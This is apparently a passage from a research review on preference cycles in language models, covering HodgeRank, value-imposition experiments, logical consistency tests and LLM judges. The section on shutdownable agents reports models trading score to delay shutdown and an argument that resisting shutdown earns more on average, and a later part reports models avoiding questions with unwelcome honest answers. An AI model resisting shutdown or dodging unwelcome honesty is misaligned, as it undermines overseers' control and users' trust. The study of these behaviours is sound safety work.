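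The sum around a triple is part of a general method for splitting any set of pairwise comparisons into a ranking and a remainder. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) treat the comparisons as flows along the edges of a network whose points are the options. They call the sum around a triangle its curl, a term from vector calculus, and show that differences between scores always have zero curl. Conversely, if every pair has been compared and every triangle has zero curl, the comparisons exactly match the differences between some set of scores.

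The method, usually called HodgeRank, uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the data. When every pair has been compared, an option's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other options, divided by the total number of options. For the second row of the table above, A, B and C score 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
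| A over B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C over A | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Imposing an additive value like this can change only the ranking part. The ranking part recovers the gaps between the imposed values, and the cyclic part recovers the preferences the model started with.

Jiang and colleagues compare the ranking problem to currency trading. If a trader can make a profit by changing dollars to euros, euros to yen and yen back to dollars, no set of prices fits all three exchange rates. Devaluing the yen by the same percentage against both other currencies does not remove the profit, because the trader buys yen once and sells them once.

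The sum of the log-odds around the cycle is a better measure of whether the cycle has weakened than the share of the variation that is cyclic. Researchers could calculate that share because the ranking and cyclic parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the squares of the original log-odds. But the share falls whenever the ranking part grows. In the earlier example, it drops from 100% to 42% and then to 4% as the imposed value gets stronger, although the cyclic part never changes.

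*HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) separates triangular cycles from longer ones that cannot be reduced to triangles. The longer kind can occur only if some pairs are not compared, as in the 2025 study of 500 outcomes, which covered roughly 5% of pairs. Statisticians have also built this distinction into newer versions of the Bradley-Terry model, such as the one in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026).

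*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar split to train language models on human preferences. Its preference model adds a separate cyclic term to the difference between two rewards. This model beat a reward-only model on RewardBench 2, which tests how well such models judge responses, but the gain the researchers highlight is only 1.23%. The design also shows how a cycle can stay hidden. A response with a large enough reward beats every member of a cycle without changing the cycle. If that response were forbidden, the model would have to choose among the others, and the cycle would start to affect its choice.

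### How the cause changes the prediction

The sum stays constant only if the imposed value adds to the model's existing preferences. If cycles come from several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, an instruction such as "Judge only by the number of lives saved" might instead make the model use one ranking for every answer. If that ranking follows the Bradley-Terry formula and the model never decides by coin toss, the sum falls to zero.

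Partial selection can have the opposite effect. In this example, the model mixes the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Within each ranking, each option beats the next 98% of the time. An instruction gradually moves the weight onto ABC, and the other two rankings share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on ABC | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum of log-odds | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
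| 33% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 88% | 88% | 20% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 96% | 96% | 5% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 98% | 98% | 0.03% | 0 | 1.0 |

The sum rises because log-odds are very sensitive to rare answers. Under the ranking ABC, C should almost never beat A, so even a 5% rate is a large departure in log-odds. Several rankings may therefore be present even when the sum does not fall. The effective number of rankings falls steadily, so researchers should estimate it too.

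If the cycle comes from scores that shift with the prompt, the sum need not shrink. Buchanan and Foster assume that a label's score is κV + ζ, where V is the option's utility, κ is a fixed scale and ζ is a shift that depends on the prompt but is the same for every label. Under this assumption, ζ cancels within each choice and the sum is zero. A nonzero sum means either that the scale changes between prompts or that the prompt affects some options more than others. A new instruction could reduce these effects, increase them or leave them unchanged.

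A push towards the first-listed option is the simplest case. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 4 and 8 and a push of 5, the log-odds sum to 5 in alphabetical order and −5 in reverse, so the two sums average to zero. An instruction that widened the gaps between the scores would remove the majority cycle but leave both sums unchanged. Researchers would therefore need to test both orders before and after imposing the value. They would also need to hold the temperature constant, because halving it doubles the sum.

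### A preferential gap created by training

Thornley's proposal for agents that allow shutdown, which first appeared in *The Shutdown Problem*, is to train them to have preferential gaps. The agent would have preferences between possible "lives" of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Under this condition, called POST, an agent might prefer making five paperclips before a noon shutdown to making four, but have no preference between any life that ends at noon and any that ends in the evening.

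Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This is stricter than the majority standard, under which an agent that picks X 65% of the time would count as preferring it. In Thornley's ice cream example, someone might always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint, yet choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint.

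The usual tests would count these choices against the agent. Suppose it chooses the chips over plain mint 99% of the time and splits evenly on the other two pairs. The log-odds of chips over mint, mint over pistachio and pistachio over chips sum to 4.6, more than twice the sum in the earlier cycle. The choices also fail weak stochastic transitivity. Mint beats pistachio half the time and pistachio beats the chips half the time, so mint should beat the chips at least half the time, but it does so only 1% of the time. The chance of a cycle in one pass is exactly 25%, the same as for coin tosses, so a high cycle rate could be a sign that the training worked.

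Forbidding an option helps to tell this gap from a cycle. If all three flavours are available, Maximality rules out plain mint. If the agent then chooses at random between the other two, forbidding plain mint changes nothing. Adding a value is a more direct test. If the value only shifts the log-odds, adding 1 to pistachio's log-odds against mint would raise its share from 50% to 73%. A POST agent should instead keep choosing at random between lives of different lengths, however much one of them improves. If an instruction to be more productive made it prefer longer lives, the gap would have closed and the safety case would weaken.

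*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* describes how researchers trained such gaps into Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reduced the reward each time the model chose a length of life it had often chosen before. They also divided its score by the best score available at that length, so longer lives brought no advantage. On new tasks, Qwen's probability of choosing a longer life fell from 99.5% to 48.7%, and Llama's from 78.9% to 50.2%. Both models still avoided the worse option at each length, but the nearly even splits between lengths could, on their own, still mean indifference.

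Thornley argues that choosing at random would not lead a capable agent to resist shutdown half the time, which would be dangerous, because such an agent will rarely be certain how long it will run. Suppose a paperclip maker that allows shutdown makes one paperclip if it stops early and three if it stops late. If it resists, it makes none if it stops early and two if it stops late, but a late stop is much more likely. Resisting produces more paperclips on average, 1.8 against 1.2. But allowing shutdown produces more at each length, so an agent that ignores how likely each length is will always allow it. Its preferences over such real-world gambles can therefore be complete, even though it lacks a preference between some guaranteed outcomes.

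Training moved the models partway towards this behaviour. When they could give up some score to make a later shutdown more likely, Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. A fully neutral agent would never make this trade. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so part of its change came from a general tendency to avoid influencing shutdown, not from the intended gap.

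Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect more coins, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins are at stake. The training study reports near-perfect usefulness for both language models, but it scores each model against the best possible result for the episode length the model chose. That measure leaves out the loss Thorstad describes, and the researchers acknowledge that total coins collected would better match the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

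## Experiments that impose a value or an objective

Predictions about cycles under an imposed value depend on the model adopting that value. Researchers have tested whether it does by stating costs, rankings and priorities in prompts, and by training models on the choices they want. Most of these experiments measure how far a model's choices move towards a target, which doesn't show whether the choices form cycles.

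### Telling a model what its mistakes cost

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical diagnosis, where a doctor has to weigh missed diseases against false alarms. The models read a description of a patient and diagnosed a condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The cases covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

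A diagnosis alone does not show how a model weighs the two errors. A model may diagnose heart disease because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it puts a heavy weight on missing it. The researchers therefore asked for the probability of disease in a separate prompt, then found the error weights that best explained the model's decisions given its probabilities.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The choice with the lowest expected penalty is to rule the disease out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. Doubling all three penalties would leave these thresholds unchanged, so the researchers report only the ratios between penalties.

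The researchers also asked each model what cost ratios it would use. The table shows how often a model chose the lowest-cost option under different sets of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the true probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, with a cost function in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
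| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The models described their own trade-offs poorly. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general did not reliably help, and for DeepSeek R1 it lowered the match from 41% to 32%. The researchers chose the fitted costs to match these decisions, which gives those costs an advantage, but two ratios are unlikely to fit individual patients by accident.

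A high match can still be weak evidence of how a model weighs errors. In some domains the models deferred on almost every patient, which a near-zero penalty for deferring explains perfectly. Flat curves passed the ladder test because of the same weakness.

The researchers then stated the three costs in the prompt and estimated the ratios again. They measured progress on a logarithmic scale, so if a model starts by treating a missed disease as twice as bad as a false alarm and the user asks for eight times as bad, reaching four times is halfway. The ratios usually moved towards the target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close to it, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek to move the wrong way. Even for GPT-5, the ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25%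 with minimal reasoning.

These results test the prediction for weighted values, which assumes that a model adds the new value to its existing preferences. Suppose a model's own costs for a missed disease and a false alarm are 2 and 1, a ratio of 2. If it adds stated costs of 8 and 1, the totals are 10 and 2, a ratio of 5, which lies between the original 2 and the target of 8. Adding positive costs always gives a ratio between the old one and the target, so the ratio can fall short of the target but cannot overshoot it or move the wrong way. Simple addition therefore fails in some settings, unless the exceptions to this rule are estimation errors. Such errors are likely where a model rarely commits to a diagnosis, because there are few decisions from which to estimate how it weighs the two mistakes. Consistent with this, the ratio between the costs of the two mistakes moved the wrong way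 more often than the relative cost of deferring did.

Supplying the true probability of disease should change only a model's beliefs, but the models also deferred less, as if deferring had become less desirable. Repeating a model's own earlier estimate in the prompt had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of supplying true probabilities by assuming that only beliefs would change, and their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefit.

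Predictions that assumed the model fully adopted the stated costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers instead used costs fitted to the model's decisions after prompting. Those same decisions determined the benefit being predicted, so the higher correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

This design cannot reveal a preference cycle, because the model chooses among all three actions at once. The prompt also asks what the model would decide if it had to give a diagnosis, which in effect forbids deferring. This question cannot test the prediction for prohibitions either, because that prediction is about removing an option the model did not choose. If the model has deferred, the question removes the option it chose. If it hasn't, its diagnosis is also its answer to this question.

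### Giving a model its own ranking

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) imposed a whole ranking of values. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. The stated ranking came from the models' comparisons of pairs of values in the abstract, and the revealed ranking came from their choices between two actions in 3,000 hypothetical moral dilemmas. Because the dilemmas are hypothetical, "revealed" means only that the model applied its values to a concrete case.

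The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation depended heavily on whether the model could decline to choose.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
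| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline, they did so on 48% to 100% of the abstract questions, and the researchers left these refusals out of the ranking. Excluding them probably reduces noise, because a forced choice between two closely matched values may depend on the wording or position of the options.

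A model that also declines to choose in the dilemmas leaves too little data to rank its values. Linking all 16 values into one ranking takes decisive answers on at least 15 of the 120 pairs, which is impossible if a model declines on more than 87.5% of them. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their low correlations do not show that their values and actions conflict.

Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, and repeated the forced dilemmas. Agreement between the models' choices and their rankings rose modestly for a few models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but fell for many others, including consistently for the Claude models. Because each model received its own ranking, a conflict with its stated values cannot explain the failure.

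Prompts like these may work less well when they include more values. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which similar prompts improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. The studies also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence at best. A ranking also does not determine whether a small gain in a higher-ranked value outweighs a large loss in a lower-ranked one, unless the model always puts the higher-ranked value first.

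The researchers ranked values by win rates in the abstract questions and by Elo scores in the dilemmas. Both methods produce a ranking even if the underlying choices are cyclic, but the published answers can be checked for cycles. If models answer almost arbitrarily when they have no preference, cycles should be less common among the comparisons they decide voluntarily than among the forced ones.

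### Reversing one priority

A simpler instruction puts one value ahead of another. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, wrote requests in which two values conflict, then reversed their priority in the system prompt without changing the request. In one example, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night. Under one system prompt, the model must protect people first, even if its answer is less complete, and under the other it must give the fully useful answer, even at some risk.

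The researchers wrote 379 requests covering sixteen pairs of values and tested five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Another model, Kimi K2.6, scored how well each response preserved each value on a scale from 0 to 100. A response counted as violating the instruction if the lower-priority value scored at least 15 points higher than the other.

The models did not follow both versions equally well. For three Qwen 2.5 models, Che and Wu tried to predict violations using only which value came first. They measured accuracy as the chance that a violating response gets a higher risk score than a compliant one. This predictor averaged between 0.69 and 0.72. It would score 0.5, the same as guessing, if a model obeyed both versions equally often. It would score about 0.71 if, for example, a model violated one version 60% of the time and the other 20%.

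For three pairs of values, including harmlessness and privacy, this score exceeded 0.875 in several models. These models must have mostly protected the same value whichever one the instruction put first. Reversing the priority in the prompt therefore does not always reverse the model's priority.

Che and Wu also tested whether the models' internal activations predict which value a response will protect. Before the Qwen models wrote anything, a predictor based on activations scored between 0.79 and 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for one based only on the text. For requests with no stated priority, the activation predictor scored 0.73 to 0.79, and the text predictor was close to guessing. Because the activation predictor forecasts what the response will protect, its forecast can differ from the priority stated in the instruction.

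The method assigns each value i a fixed number λ(i) and computes

margin of value i over value j = (λ(i) − λ(j)) · z

where z is a single quantity read from the activations and depends on the request, the instructions and any response so far. A positive margin favours value i. After learning the λs from some pairs, the method could predict outcomes for a pair it had no labels for. Its average score across the five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, though it was weaker for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy.

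For any fixed z, the margins follow from differences between numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. But z can change between prompts. Suppose A, B and C have λ values of 2, 1 and 0. If z is 1 when the model compares A with B and B with C, but −1 when it compares A with C, the margins favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Token scores can produce a cycle in the same way.

The researchers also controlled z directly in Qwen 2.5 7B by setting the activations along this direction to a chosen level while the model read and wrote. Switching from a negative to a positive level moved the responses an average of 42.8 points towards the intended value, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for a random direction. Holding z at one positive level for every comparison would directly test whether cycles come from shifts in z, since this would remove all cycles if the formula fully described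 the model's choices. Measuring how far the responses move for each pair does not answer that question.

### Training a model towards a group's choices

Training changes the model itself, so the value does not have to appear in every prompt. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. For each question, a larger Llama model played six Americans, whose ages, occupations, incomes and other details came from census data, and each voted for one of two outcomes. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the smaller model learned to choose it with a probability of two-thirds. A second part of the training objective kept the smaller model's activations on ordinary text close to what they were before training.

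The researchers used 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes and held out a fifth for testing. On the test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias visibly decreased. The model had therefore not just memorized answers, although the test questions were about the same set of outcomes as the training questions.

Six votes are a noisy measure of what a population wants. If 60% of simulated Americans preferred an outcome and the six voted independently, that outcome would win a majority 54% of the time, tie 28% and lose 18%. Agreement above 90% suggests that most of the votes were more one-sided than this.

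The target comes from votes, so it may also contain cycles, as in Condorcet's example. A model that learned such majorities perfectly would reproduce the cycle, so training on a group's votes can add cycles as well as remove them. Researchers can check the target for cycles by looking at triples of outcomes for which the test questions include all three comparisons. If the 2,550 test questions are a random sample of pairs, there should be about 430 such triples.

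The trained preferences did not fully carry over to open-ended questions. The model chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility in 36.6% of its free-form decisions before training and in 30.0% afterwards. The researchers describe this behaviour as mostly preserved, but the rate fell by nearly a fifth even as the model's forced choices moved much closer to the target.

### Training a chosen attitude to risk

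Buchanan and Foster gave a model an explicit utility function instead of a group's votes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on choices between portfolios so that its log-odds for A over B would match

κ(Δμ − β\*ΔR)

Here Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR is the difference in σ² + μ², β\* is the chosen level of risk aversion and κ controls how decisive the choices are. Training reduced the average squared gap between the model's log-odds and these targets. One version was trained with a β\* of 0.0001, which means almost no risk aversion, and the other with 0.0045. The original model's estimated β was 0.009, so both versions learned to accept more risk.

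The table compares the original model with the two trained versions, which the researchers tested on portfolio choices they had not used in training. The third row uses the fitted formula to compare two portfolios, one with a 12% return and a 35% standard deviation and the other with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. The last row converts the effect of adding an inferior third portfolio into percentage points of return.

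| | Original model | Target of 0.0001 | Target of 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk aversion | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Log-odds per point of return (κ) | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| Predicted chance of choosing the riskier portfolio | 46% | 99.9% | 72% |
| Symmetry between identical portfolios (1 is perfect) | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Transitivity (1 is perfect) | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
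| Effect of adding an inferior portfolio | 4.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

The training worked well. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of the estimates, but with their reported standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors away, which is outside those intervals. The differences are tiny in practice, so they have little effect on the conclusion that training can install a chosen attitude to risk.

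Adding an inferior portfolio to the menu is the closest these experiments come to testing a prohibition, because forbidding that portfolio would remove it from the menu. On the researchers' score, where lower means more sensitive to the extra option, the more risk-averse version scored 0.800 and the original model 0.920. But that score depends on how decisive a model is. Measured in returns, the extra portfolio affected both trained versions much less than the original, so they were better at keeping a preference fixed when the menu changed, which the prediction for prohibitions requires.

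### Counting cycles before and after

Buchanan and Foster's experiment is also the only one of these that reports transitivity both before and after imposing an objective. Among triples whose first two choices formed a chain, 0.6% were cycles in the original model. The share fell to zero with one target and rose to 4.2% with the other.

These percentages may represent very few cycles. The original test used 1,080 prompts, enough for 180 triples with each pair in both orders. With that many triples, a score of 0.994 means a single cycle. One cycle in 24 triples would give the trained model's score of 0.958, so the apparent rise in the cycle rate could come from one cycle in a smaller test. The results are consistent with a small reduction, no change or a small increase in that rate.

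Even a clear change in the cycle rate would not test the prediction about adding a weighted value. That prediction assumes that the model keeps its old preferences, but the researchers trained the model to replace its old log-odds with differences between scores. If that training succeeded completely, it would leave no cycles.

The utility formula fits better after training, but this does not prove that the inconsistencies shrank, either. The formula left 11% of the variation in log-odds unexplained in the original model and less than 1% in the trained versions. However, κ also rose roughly 26-fold and 18-fold, which makes the explained part much larger, so the unexplained part could be as large as before and still account for a smaller share. To settle this, researchers would have to publish the log-odds around each triple before and after training.

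Claims about cycles among broad values need care. *The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 3,302 moral dilemmas that become more serious over five steps. At each step, the model saw the earlier steps and its choices in them. The researchers labelled every action with a value such as care, fairness or loyalty and counted how often each value won. They report cycles in several models' preferences, although they did not impose a value.

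| Comparison | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | GLM-4-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care over sanctity | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Sanctity over fairness | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| Care over fairness | 52% | 53% | 54% |

Care beats both other values and sanctity beats fairness, so the majority choices fit the ranking care, sanctity, fairness, and none of these results is a cycle. Wu and colleagues treat the near-tie between care and fairness as a break in the ranking, but it violates only the strong and moderate forms of stochastic transitivity. For DeepSeek, they describe another set of results as consistent: care over fairness at 52%, fairness over liberty at 77% and care over liberty at 70%. Those rates also violate the strong form, which requires care to beat liberty at least 77% of the time.

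Even a true majority cycle among these labels would be weak evidence of cyclic preferences. "Care" might mean saving a life in one dilemma and sparing someone's feelings in another, so it is not the same option in both comparisons. The same problem applies to looking for cycles in Che and Wu's data. Their pairs include all three comparisons between honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, but each pair has its own requests.

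The moral dilemmas show how much context can change an apparent priority. Llama 3 70B favoured authority over liberty 62% of the time at the first step and 33% at the last. It favoured loyalty over sanctity 22% of the time at the first step and 59% at the last. The situations changed between steps, so these reversals may be reasonable. A study that imposes a value would have to keep the situations fixed to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the situation.

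### Whether measured preferences affect later behaviour

An imposed value matters most if it also affects what a model does outside the test. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama et al., 2026) takes up this question. Wang and colleagues cite it when discussing the worry that models may steer conversations towards tasks they prefer or put less effort into tasks they do not. Wang and colleagues also report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work and found no reliable effect.

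That null result may have occurred because the preferences were too weak, the models were already working as well as they could, or an offer in a prompt does not function as a reward. A model can rank outcomes consistently without tending to work harder for the ones it ranks highly, which would limit the effect of changing its forced choices.

Preferences seem to influence which tasks a model takes on. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models had to answer the question they chose. They favoured questions that allowed a very helpful answer, an effect of 204 Elo points, which corresponds to choosing such a question 76% of the time over an otherwise equal one. They avoided questions with a high risk of harm, where the effect was −120 points, or 33% of the time. These choices may reflect imposed values, since developers train models to be helpful and harmless, but the experiment cannot establish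 this because it did not test the same models before that training.

Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect was −310 points, or a 14% chance of choosing such a question over an otherwise equal one. A developer who checked only whether the answers were honest would miss this tendency, because it affects which questions the model chooses to answer. Tests of an imposed value therefore need to cover which tasks a model chooses as well as how well it does them.

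### Predictions that remain untested

The experiments show that prompts and training can move a model's choices towards a target, and that training does so more precisely. They do not test most of the predictions about cycles.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding an option the model did not choose can change its choice | Adding an inferior portfolio changes the odds between two others | A known cycle, with each unchosen option forbidden in turn |
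| A strict priority removes cycles between classes of options but not within them | Reversing a priority clause only partly reverses behaviour | Cycle counts within and across the classes |
| A priority that ignores small differences can create cycles | None of these experiments | Options whose safety varies in small steps |
| Adding a weighted value leaves the sum of log-odds around a cycle unchanged | Stated medical costs sometimes have effects that addition cannot explain | Log-odds for all three pairs, before and after |
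| A value that cancels the model's own ranking can expose a cycle | None of these experiments | A value that favours the options the model usually ranks lowest |
| Moving a model gradually to a single ranking can raise the sum before it falls | Two training studies compare only the start and the end | Measurements at several stages of training |
| A preferential gap stays open when one option gains value | Many models answer "equal" or "depends" when they can | The same pairs after the value has improved one option |

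The test for weighted values would take fairly little compute with an open model. Sixty options form 1,770 pairs, so asking about every pair in both orders takes 3,540 prompts, and the token probabilities give the log-odds without repeated sampling. The options also form 34,220 triples. At the 1.9% rate found among moral wrongs, about 650 of these would be cycles, although many might be near-ties. Repeating the test with a value imposed at three strengths would bring the total to 14,160 prompts.

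## Consistency tests borrowed from logic

If one event happened before a second, and the second before a third, then the first happened before the third. Accepting the first two claims and denying the last is a logical mistake, whatever the events are. Some researchers test language models' preferences for the same kind of consistency, treating "better than" as a relation like "before". It is debatable whether preferences must obey the same rules, but the tests also apply to probabilities, where the case for consistency is stronger.

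### Three rules for comparisons

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, treated a model as a function that takes two items and returns a winner. They tested ten models on three tasks: judging which of two summaries was more coherent, which of two documents was more relevant to a query, and which of two events came first.

The researchers checked three rules: transitivity, commutativity and negation invariance. Commutativity requires the model to pick the same winner when the two items swap places, so any option-order effect violates it. Negation invariance requires the opposite answer to the opposite question. For example, if a model picks summary A as more coherent than B, it should pick B when asked which is less coherent.

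Their transitivity score for sets of K items is the share of randomly drawn sets that contain no cycle:

s(K) = (sets of K items without a cycle) / (sets drawn)

Consistency tests are harder to pass with larger sets of items. K items form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with two possible winners, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) patterns of choice, and only K! of them fit a ranking.

| Items | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Patterns that fit a ranking | Score from coin tosses |
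|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |

The paper gives the number of patterns as 2^K. This is correct for three items, but for five items it gives only 32 patterns, fewer than the 120 possible rankings of those items.

Liu and colleagues score sets of five items. A score of 95% means that 5% of the sets contain a cycle. Each of those sets has between one and five cyclic triples out of ten, so the cycle rate among triples is between 0.5% and 2.5%. The 1.9% rate found among moral wrongs falls within that range.

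On the summaries, the models scored 83 to 96% for transitivity, but only 53 to 78% for commutativity and 49 to 85% for negation invariance. Random answers would score 50% on each of the last two. Mistral 7B scored 95% for transitivity, 60% for commutativity and 51% for negation invariance. Position bias can produce this combination, because a model that always picks the first-listed item can still form a perfect ranking but scores zero on the other two rules.

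Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the transitivity score in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. Mistral 7B's score on the summaries fell from 95% to 65%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning applies different standards to different comparisons, which would resemble switching between attributes. Tak and colleagues found that models trained to reason complied better with similar requirements, but Liu and colleagues tested older models that were only prompted to reason.

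Transitivity matters when a program uses a model to sort a list. A sorting algorithm saves time by skipping the comparison between A and C when A has beaten B and B has beaten C. Liu and colleagues tried this with five models and concluded that more transitive models produced better rankings. However, Mistral 7B had the second-highest transitivity score of the five and produced the worst ranking. Ranking quality correlated more closely with the models' agreement with human judges on single pairs than with their transitivity.

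### Training on repaired comparisons

The researchers also tried to make a model more consistent by cleaning its training data. They started with 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10% of them to simulate mistakes. Their method, REPAIR, scores each summary by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of comparisons it was in. It then ranks the summaries by score and replaces the original comparisons with those the ranking implies. In a simple three-way cycle, every summary has one win and one loss, so all three score zero and the method cannot rank them.

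Liu and colleagues trained three copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on different versions of the data and tested them on 200 new cases.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, sets of five | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with 10% reversed | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
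| Repaired comparisons plus negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the comparisons, even with the mistakes left in, produced most of the improvement in transitivity and commutativity. Repairing the mistakes added another 3.5 points of transitivity and 2.8 of commutativity, though some of that gain may have come from the repaired set being about twice as large. Negation invariance improved only when the training included negated questions, so learning to rank summaries consistently did not teach the model to reverse its answer when a question was negated. None of the repairs improved the model's agreement with people.

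### Cycles in models that grade text

Developers often use one language model to grade other models' answers. The benchmark AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by how often a judge model prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges' preferences are transitive. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs, and the researchers averaged its preferences over both orders of presentation.

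With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, transitivity failed on 4.0% of instructions when the three models being compared differed widely in quality and on 8.5% when they were about equally good. This fits the idea that cycles are most common among near-ties. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21 to 23% regardless of the gap in quality, close to the 25% that random choices would produce. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where swapping changed none of its verdicts, so position was not the only cause.

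Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, but the ranking still depended on the baseline. When they used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 65% | A |
| Y | 60% | 65% | B |

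Every majority choice is consistent with a ranking that puts A first, but ranking the options by their win rates against Y puts B first. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, as do the dips on the ladders of improving outcomes.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so that no single opponent decides the order. This raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 82.1% to 86.3%. With 20 models, that reduces the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. The improvement is small, and the method needs many more comparisons. Matching each new model against opponents of similar strength gives almost the same result with about five opponents instead of 19.

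Changing the prompt helped less. A checklist of criteria slightly reduced the number of cycles. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of position but increased the number of cycles. Letting the judge declare a tie increased both the effect of position and the number of cycles, so giving a model more options than a forced choice does not necessarily make it more consistent.

More recent judges also produce cycles. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three models as judges. Transitivity failed in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the testable triples are those whose first two choices form a chain, as in the portfolio test, cycles would make up about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples.

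The three judges each agreed with people on 68 or 69% of pairs, even though their failure rates differed by a factor of three. A judge's consistency is therefore a poor indicator of its accuracy here.

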